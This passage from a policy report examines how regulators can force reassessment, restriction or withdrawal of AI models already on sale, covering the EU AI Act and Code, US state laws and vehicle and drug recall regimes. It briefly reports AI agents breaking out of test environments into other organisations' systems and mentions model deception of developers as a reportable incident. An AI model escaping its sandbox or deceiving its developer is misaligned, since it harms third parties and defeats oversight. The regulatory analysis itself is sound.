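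The deadline is vague. The company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. The Code is stricter when the company changes the model on purpose. In that case, the company must complete the assessment and the report before it offers the changed model.

Measure 7.6 also requires a signatory to give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, again based on a full assessment. The signatory can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk.

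If a model turns out to have always been more capable than its score suggested, a developer could reasonably argue that the exception for unchanged models still applies, since the weights are the same. It could also believe, without retesting, that nothing had changed. The six-month interval therefore offers little protection against an estimate that was too low from the start. To guard against such estimates, the EU relies mainly on the duty to act on new grounds, and on developers noticing them.

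To qualify for the exception for similarly safe models, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because a new scaffold shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the assessments it skipped. This prevents one mistaken estimate from clearing a whole series of models indefinitely, but six months is a long time to leave those models on sale with no valid clearance.

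### Incident reports

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadlines run from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model helped cause the incident. Except in unusual circumstances, the company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

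A published benchmark score is not a serious incident, so Commitment 9 would not require the developer in the example to report the score of 55. But an incident can trigger a reassessment under Measure 7.6, even if it involves another company's model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, any signatory with a similar model on the market had a reason to check whether its own assessment was still valid.

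### A new scaffold under the Code

Suppose the developer in the example has signed the Code. The developer's threshold is 50%, and its case for release depended on the model staying below that. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later gains in capability. Suppose the developer set this margin at 15 points, and so treated the model's score of 30% as 45%. A scaffold that added 5 points would not undermine the case for release, but the published scaffold adds 25, which is more than the margin.

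The developer should find the scaffold through its monitoring. It may suspect that the outside group tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, and it can check this in a few days by running the scaffold on new ones. If the model scores around 35, the old case probably still holds. If it scores around 55 again, the developer has reasonable grounds to think that its case has failed and must begin a full assessment.

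The developer can't reuse its old scaffold for that assessment, because the Code requires elicitation at least as good as that of the relevant misusers, who can now download the new scaffold. If it then finds the risks unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to strengthen its protections and, as necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After confirming the updated report, the developer has five business days to give it to the AI Office. That makes about five weeks, not counting the time to write the report and decide what to do. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days for delivery if the developer sends an interim report at once. Under Anthropic's policy alone, the public could wait about seven months for a revised assessment, and the company might not have run any new tests.

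This all depends on the developer noticing the new scaffold and taking it seriously. If it doesn't, the AI Office might still catch the omission, because the Model Report must describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who knew of the new scaffold could see from the report that the developer had used an older one.

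### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These "large frontier developers" must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

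The outside group's scaffold would not lead to a new summary, because the developer has not modified anything. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This requirement covers only risks from their own internal use of the models. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the approach as "No rigid testing regime".

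Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, other harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability before anyone uses it does not have to report it. This fits poorly with the legislature's reason for requiring incident reports, which was to let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge.

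The law may still affect reassessment indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework promises to repeat screening tests at least every six months, as Microsoft's does, the developer must do so. It can drop the promise, but must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that had confirmed the score of 55 would risk violating this rule if it kept telling customers that the model could not do these tasks.

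Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the Act a "foundational but limited" regime. That description is fair for released models, because the developer decides how much it must do after release.

The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so New York adds no duty to retest an unchanged model. It does shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one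 has. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The duties to publish a framework and commission a yearly independent audit start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

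Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors report on a developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. They don't test the models, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as safety audits of frontier models. If the developer promised to retest in its framework, the auditor can check whether it did. Without that promise, a developer can pass the audit with a capability estimate that is two years old.

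A separate bill from February 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required developers to publish a risk assessment report at least every 90 days. SB 315 contains no such interval for deployed models.

| Rule | Applies from | Main duties after release | Must the developer reassess an unchanged model? |
|---|---|---|---|
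| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Assess and mitigate risks from use; report serious incidents | Not expressly; no interval or trigger |
| EU Code, for signatories | On signing | Monitoring; light tests; updated Model Reports; incident reports in 2–15 days | Yes, if new grounds undermine the case for release |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Yearly framework review; incident reports in 15 days | Only if its own framework requires it |
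| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yearly framework review; incident reports in 72 hours | Only if its own framework requires it |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Yearly framework review and compliance audit; incident reports in 72 hours | Only if its own framework requires it |

### Whether fixed reports divert safety staff

AI companies usually object that a fixed interval would take staff away from testing models and building safeguards to write reports. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its three-month testing cycle gives this objection some support.

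The burden of these evaluations could be large. The Code requires every signatory to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If one team evaluated them in turn, at 20 business days each, it would need 80 of the roughly 130 working days in six months, or more than 60%. Large companies can run the evaluations in parallel, but specialists in biological weapons are scarce and would still have to do their share.

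The drafters' reply is in the Safety and Security chapter. Under one of its opening principles, the depth of assessment and reporting should be proportionate to the risk, and companies need not repeat work that is still appropriate. This is why Measure 7.6 has exceptions. Companies can also cover several related models in one report and share evaluation methods, and smaller companies can give less detail. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They warned that the $10^{25}$ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to keep the duties aimed at the most advanced ones.

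This answers much of the complaint about workload, since a developer with an unchanged model and no new evidence may have very little to do. But it reduces work partly by letting the developer skip the regular report on a model whose capability it may have underestimated. A better rule would use the same staff time to require one quick test every six months, with the best elicitation methods published since the last test, and a full assessment only for models whose scores changed. Companies could already design the Code's lighter-touch evaluations this way.

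Officials also need time to read what companies send them. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They worried in July 2025 that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments, and they proposed a foresight unit to do it. Without such a unit, the AI Office may first learn of a new scaffold from a developer's report. In that case, it could not tell if a developer had left a scaffold out.

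## The case for government power to withdraw a model

When a reassessment shows that a model already on sale is dangerous, the developer has to weigh its revenue against the safety of people who are mostly not its customers. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million a month in profit and is worth another $150 million a month to its users. A new scaffold then makes the model useful to attackers, creating a 1% chance each month of an attack that would cost hospitals, power companies and the public $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a month, twice what the model is worth to the developer and its users together. But if the courts would make the developer pay at most $2 billion, its own expected loss is only $20 million a month, so it still makes more money by keeping the model on sale.

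These figures are invented, but the gap they illustrate is the main reason to give government this power. The victims of such an attack have no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. Suing afterwards helps them only if they can show which model the attacker used, and a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets. If the developer withdraws its model, customers may move to a rival's equally dangerous one, but a regulator could restrict both.

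Some developers may be willing to withdraw a model but unable to, because they haven't noticed the behaviour that would justify it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

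### How the EU can act against a model

The EU has the most developed powers of this kind. They took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The European Commission's online answer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as officials' first choice. The Commission may use its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

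The mildest formal power is to ask for information. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

The Commission can also test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the Board, which represents the member states. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt such an investigation. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes alerts as appropriate when the panel has reason to suspect a concrete and identifiable risk.

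This lets outside evidence reach the AI Office without going through the developer. If the developer in the earlier worked example ignored the scaffold that took its model from 30 to 55, or left it out of its report, a panel member could still notice it, and the panel could alert the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests. Evaluators with the weights could test the model as thoroughly as its developer can.

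If the Commission wants something done about the model, it turns to the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request a provider to:

- comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

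The requirement of serious and substantiated concern applies only to mitigation. On a literal reading, the Commission needs less evidence to request a withdrawal than to request a mitigation such as a better classifier. A court may well apply a stricter test to withdrawals, since EU measures have to be proportionate.

A provider could also argue that the Commission must first show a breach of the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 164* presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce providers' obligations. The developer in the example tested its model carefully and was wrong, which is not obviously a breach. But Article 55 requires the developer to keep mitigating systemic risks after release. If it confirmed the score of 55 and did nothing, that would be much easier to call a breach than the original low score.

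Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, the provider might promise identity checks for customers who want hacking help and a new test every three months. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, in which companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. He warns that accepting vague assurances without binding force would show providers that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

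### Fines and urgent orders

Article 93 speaks of requests, and the penalty for refusing one is a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information and denying access to a model. (Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the article has no such tier.)

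A fine of this size may not be enough to make a company comply. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk at most €1.2 billion, and a leading model could bring in more than that. The article mentions periodic penalty payments, which would make continued refusal more expensive, but sets no rate for them.

Fines also take time, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents on which the findings rely, with confidential parts removed. It can then challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

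In emergencies, the procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning a finding that looks justified before a full investigation.

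Interim measures are the closest thing the EU has to an emergency stop, but they require an apparent infringement, so a provider that has followed the rules could contest an order even if its model is dangerous. Their legal basis is also open to challenge, because the regulation rests on Articles 92 and 101, which authorise the Commission to set procedures for evaluations and fines but do not mention interim measures.

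If the Commission closes proceedings without a fine, it can reopen them when the provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly. It could therefore reopen a case if a scaffold published a year after the case closed significantly changed those risks.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall", but only for AI systems. A model is the trained core, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chat app. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies once deployers have the system, and means any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

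The definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall" cover only AI systems, which looks odd because the definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" all explicitly cover general-purpose models. Article 93 also allows the Commission to request that a provider "withdraw or recall the model". The natural solution is to apply the definitions for systems to models by analogy, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

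The analogy works well for a model behind an API. When the developer switches off its servers in the EU, it stops new supply and disables existing use at the same time. A recall would have a further effect only where others, such as a cloud partner or a bank, run copies of the model on their own machines.

Models with published weights are harder to remove from use. The provider could withdraw the model by taking down its download page. A recall "aims" to disable the model's use, so the provider might comply by asking other websites to delete their copies and telling known users to stop, even if thousands of copies kept running. The definition of recall also concerns systems in the hands of deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so on a strict analogy a recall would not cover a copy on a hobbyist's computer. Because Article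 93 addresses providers, it gives the Commission no direct power over a third party who holds the weights.

Withdrawal has a geographical limit too. The Act defines "making available" as supply on the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking European customers. An attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a hospital in Lyon. But losing a market this large puts commercial pressure on the provider to fix the model everywhere.

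### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has so far used only its power to request information, and it sent its first formal requests in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler represents AI providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

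According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. These requests are directly relevant to reassessment because a developer would have to describe how it watches for new capabilities in a model it already sells.

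The European Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

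In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarised Euronews as reporting an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers contested the Act's reach. The lawyers have some grounds, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test.

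On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reports that she described investigations as a possible later step, so the AI Office had probably not opened formal proceedings in October.

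The Commission was still questioning the two companies on 24 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 2 December it sent more requests to technology companies, this time about apps that create fake nude images. But *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains that the Commission made those requests under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

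| EU power | What it requires | Announced use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | August requests; further questions in November |
| Evaluate a model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None found |
| Make commitments binding | An offer from the provider during structured dialogue | None found |
| Request mitigation | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | None found |
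| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | None found |
| Order interim measures | Urgency and an apparent infringement | None found |
| Impose a fine | Intent or negligence, and a chance to reply | None found |

Four months is a short time, and an evaluation could be under way in private. Still, nobody yet knows how long the Commission would take to withdraw a model after a worrying score.

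### The United States, Britain and China

The United States has recall systems for vehicles, drugs and medical devices but no general statute for recalling an AI model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI regulation. State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and penalties.

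The US government can still remove a model from use indirectly. It did so in June 2026, when the export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and the directive covered only foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept access.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 cannot replace a recall statute, because a president can direct how agencies use their existing powers but cannot create a general recall power over private companies by order alone. The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to force a company to withdraw a model.

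Britain has no equivalent of Article 93 either. AISI tests models and publishes what it finds, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

China exercises more control at the point of release. Zhang and colleagues describe the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, which require providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. As issued, the Measures also let authorities order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. This power covers released models, but it depends on a breach of rules that deal largely with content.

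China's written plans for AI emergencies go further. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, updated that September, sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues consider prevention underdeveloped and want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, with thresholds and safeguards that developers set in advance. Without such tests, officials with the power to suspend a service might get no warning that they should use it.

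### Treating a weakened safety claim as an incident

A proposal for the United States would supply that warning. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable danger of, say, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would then count as an incident, even if nobody has been harmed.

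Under this definition, the outside group's result with its scaffold could count as an incident. Suppose the developer had cited the score of 30 as evidence that its model could not carry out a certain class of attack. The score of 55 weakens that claim, so the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. Under California's law, the developer would have no incident to report until something went wrong.

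The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. Afterwards it could examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Ortega's examples of containment include restoring a power grid and speeding up vaccine production. These measures respond to an attack that has already begun, so a legislature that also wanted the agency to be able to suspend a model would be wise to state that power explicitly in the law.

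Ortega defends the broad definition by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. In 2024 a US nuclear operator had to report that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although no meltdown was imminent. Regulators want to know about a failed protection before it is needed. An inability argument serves as a similar protection against harm from an AI model.

The trouble is the word "weakens". Write $C$ for the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous task, and $E$ for a new piece of evidence. Strictly, $E$ weakens $C$ whenever

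$$P(C \mid E) < P(C).$$

A scaffold that raised the score from 30 to 31 or a slightly worrying blog post would meet this condition. Developers might send the agency hundreds of reports that change nothing. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for future work. One option is to require a report only when the probability of $C$ falls below a level fixed in advance, or when the new score uses up the safety margin. That would resemble the EU Code's test of whether new information has "materially undermined" the case for release, but with a 24-hour deadline to tell the government.

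Developers would also have an incentive to claim as little as possible, since a case with few claims produces few incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He doesn't settle how the rules would apply to open-weight models, whose developers may never see how people use them. The host might have to report incidents instead.

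### Whether governments would use the power well

The most common practical objection is that officials lack the expertise to second-guess a leading AI company. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate and says qualified independent evaluators are in even shorter supply. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The procedural rules could reduce the supply of evaluators further. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months, and many of the best evaluators gained their experience through such contracts.

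The Commission has begun to add capacity. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Officials don't need as many researchers as a developer has. To check the result in the example, they would need the published scaffold, a fresh set of hacking tasks and access to the model, and the check would take far less work than inventing the scaffold or assessing the model from the beginning.

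The objection that governments could misuse this power for political ends is harder to answer. A government could withdraw a model to punish a company that criticises it or to protect a domestic rival, and cite secret evidence of danger in either case. Such decisions can quickly become contentious, as when Anthropic disputed the technical grounds for the June directive. The EU's protections are fairly strong on paper. Providers can see much of the evidence against them and reply before being fined, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act.

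But court review may come too late to help the provider, because a model can lose most of its commercial value in the months a case takes. The procedural regulation also sets no maximum length for interim measures. A better rule would make them expire after a few weeks unless the Commission published its reasons and renewed them. That would still leave time to confirm a test result, and would make it harder to keep a company out of the market on a pretext.

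A power to withdraw also gives developers one more reason not to retest. This is a serious drawback, so the power works best alongside a duty to reassess and evaluations that don't depend on the developer. The Commission's whistleblower tool also helps, since a company that hides a result has to trust everyone who saw it not to report it.

Governments have not agreed on how much proof a withdrawal needs. The EU's AI Act alone has three standards: "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal, "serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation, and an apparent infringement for urgent orders. It doesn't attach a test score or probability to any of them. Supporters of the power can reply that a regulator can require different amounts of proof for different actions. For example, it could limit hacking requests for two weeks based on a single replicated result, but require much more evidence before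 withdrawing the model from all customers.

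## The case for copying vehicle, drug and device recalls

Regulators of cars, drugs and medical devices have had decades to work out how much proof they need before acting against a product already on sale. Many proposals for regulating AI borrow from them, especially from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs and devices.

Vehicles, drugs and medical devices are all subject to recalls, but under different rules. A US carmaker can sell a new model without government approval, but must fix it for free if it proves defective. A drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug, and the FDA's main power afterwards is to change or end that approval. The FDA can order a recall of a dangerous medical device, but for most drugs it can only ask for one.

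### Vehicles

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires manufacturers to recall vehicles that have a safety defect or don't meet a federal safety standard. A defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents is enough to require a recall, even if no one has been hurt.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (*49 C.F.R. Part 573*) gives vehicle manufacturers five working days to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. International Harvester, a truck maker, asked for 15 days (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*), but the limit is still five.

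The deadline runs from when someone determines that the defect affects safety, so a company that puts off that decision also puts off the report. General Motors paid a $35 million penalty in 2014 for reporting a faulty ignition switch late, after some of its staff had known of the problem for years. NHTSA also regularly collects data from larger manufacturers on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so that it depends less on companies' own conclusions.

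Either the manufacturer or NHTSA can decide that a recall is necessary. If they disagree, NHTSA can publish an initial decision, hold a public meeting and then order the recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in court. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

The remedy is normally a free repair, though the law also allows a replacement or a refund. According to NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of filing its recall report. If the final remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer sends an interim letter, then a second one when the remedy is available. Dealers may not deliver a new vehicle under recall until they have fixed it. For the most dangerous defects, owners may get a warning not to drive the car, or to park it away from buildings.

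Most remedies arrive quickly, but the largest recalls tend to take longer. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026), 79% of recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy available within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles. For 6 million vehicles, 4% of the total, the remedy took more than a year.

Manufacturers then report their progress for eight quarters, followed by three annual reports. NHTSA calculates

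$$\text{completion rate} = \frac{\text{vehicles remedied}}{\text{vehicles recalled} - \text{vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach}}.$$

On average, only 62.1% of the light vehicles that the major manufacturers recalled between 2018 and 2022 had been fixed by the fifth quarterly report, more than a year after a remedy became available. The share varied with the manufacturer, the age of the vehicles and the delay before the remedy was ready. NHTSA admits that it can't verify the manufacturers' counts.

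Over-the-air updates make it much easier to reach owners. Tesla used one to fix software that could fail to detect an unlatched hood, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) puts completion at about 99% of 1.8 million cars after six quarters. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) puts completion at 75% of 487 cars at the same stage for a Tesla recall involving a physical part, an air bag that could tear. The second recall is tiny, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a difference is unsurprising because owners don't have to book an appointment for a download.

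Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it wouldn't send owners letters about one small recall, because all 25 cars had installed the new software before the notification deadline. Software fixes now matter to the whole industry. The firm Recall Masters counted 119 US recall campaigns for software defects in 2025, affecting 8.19 million vehicles, according to Digital Dealer.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall is a good test of software remedies because almost every car received the update, yet the regulator still doubted that it worked.

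Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

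NHTSA wanted to know whether an attentive driver could have reacted in time. It had good enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of these the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In a partly different set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, so NHTSA concluded that the requirements were too weak.

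Tesla could not have identified every crash with Autopilot engaged from its own data. It mostly received data on crashes that set off an air bag or similar device, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. NHTSA found some of the crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

After meeting with NHTSA in autumn 2023, Tesla decided on 5 December to recall 2,031,220 cars. It filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) on 12 December and began sending out the software at about the same time. The filing met the five-working-day deadline, but it came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation. Tesla wrote that it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The vehicle rules let a company recall a product without admitting that the regulator is right.

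The defect was in Autopilot's controls, which, according to Tesla's report, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". In this report's terms, that is a failure of safeguards. It is an unusual defect for a car, because no part had broken and Autopilot drove no better or worse than before.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, so that drivers would notice more easily when it switched off;
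- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after a driver turned Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings;
- larger and higher alerts on the screens of two models.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation of the defect and opened another into the remedy. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software, of the same three types as before. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners had to turn on the single-pull option in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the new attention checks since releasing them.

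The 20 crashes don't show that the remedy failed. Two million cars will have some crashes in four months with any software, and if the remedy had cut the number from 40 to 20, it would have been a success. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, split by whether the car had the remedy, along with counts of warnings and suspensions. It could then compare crash rates with and without the remedy. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

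Tesla had remedied 98.4% of the recalled cars by the fifth quarterly report, against an industry average of 62.1%, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But a car counts as remedied once it has the software, even if the driver hasn't turned on the optional part, so completion rates measure how widely a fix has been installed but not how well it works.

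Tesla also released updates for skidding and for collisions in turning lanes, both problems that NHTSA had raised, but did not include them in the recall. NHTSA asks why in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). An update outside a recall may fix the same danger, but the company doesn't have to notify owners or report completion, and nobody formally admits that a defect existed.

NHTSA sometimes accepts this. In April 2026, it closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move parked Teslas by phone, after the company had improved the software, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The incidents it investigated had caused minor damage and no reported injuries. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had found the feature free of defects.

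### Drugs

Drug companies have to report harm before anyone knows whether the drug caused it. Under FDA rules, a company has 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is serious and missing from the drug's label. Other side effects go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years and then yearly. Doctors and patients can report to the FDA directly, and the agency also searches insurance claims and health records.

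Reports of this kind are good for detecting rare and striking harms, such as sudden liver failure in a healthy young person. Somebody has to run a study to detect that a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, because each case looks like bad luck and reports are unlikely to reveal the pattern.

Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order a company to carry out a study or trial of a drug after approval to assess a known serious risk, follow up signs of one, or look for one that the data suggest is possible. If the drug is already on the market and the FDA did not require the study at approval, the agency needs "new safety information". Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, this can be a new analysis of existing data. The company may therefore have to do more work even if the drug is unchanged and the only evidence comes from the old trials.

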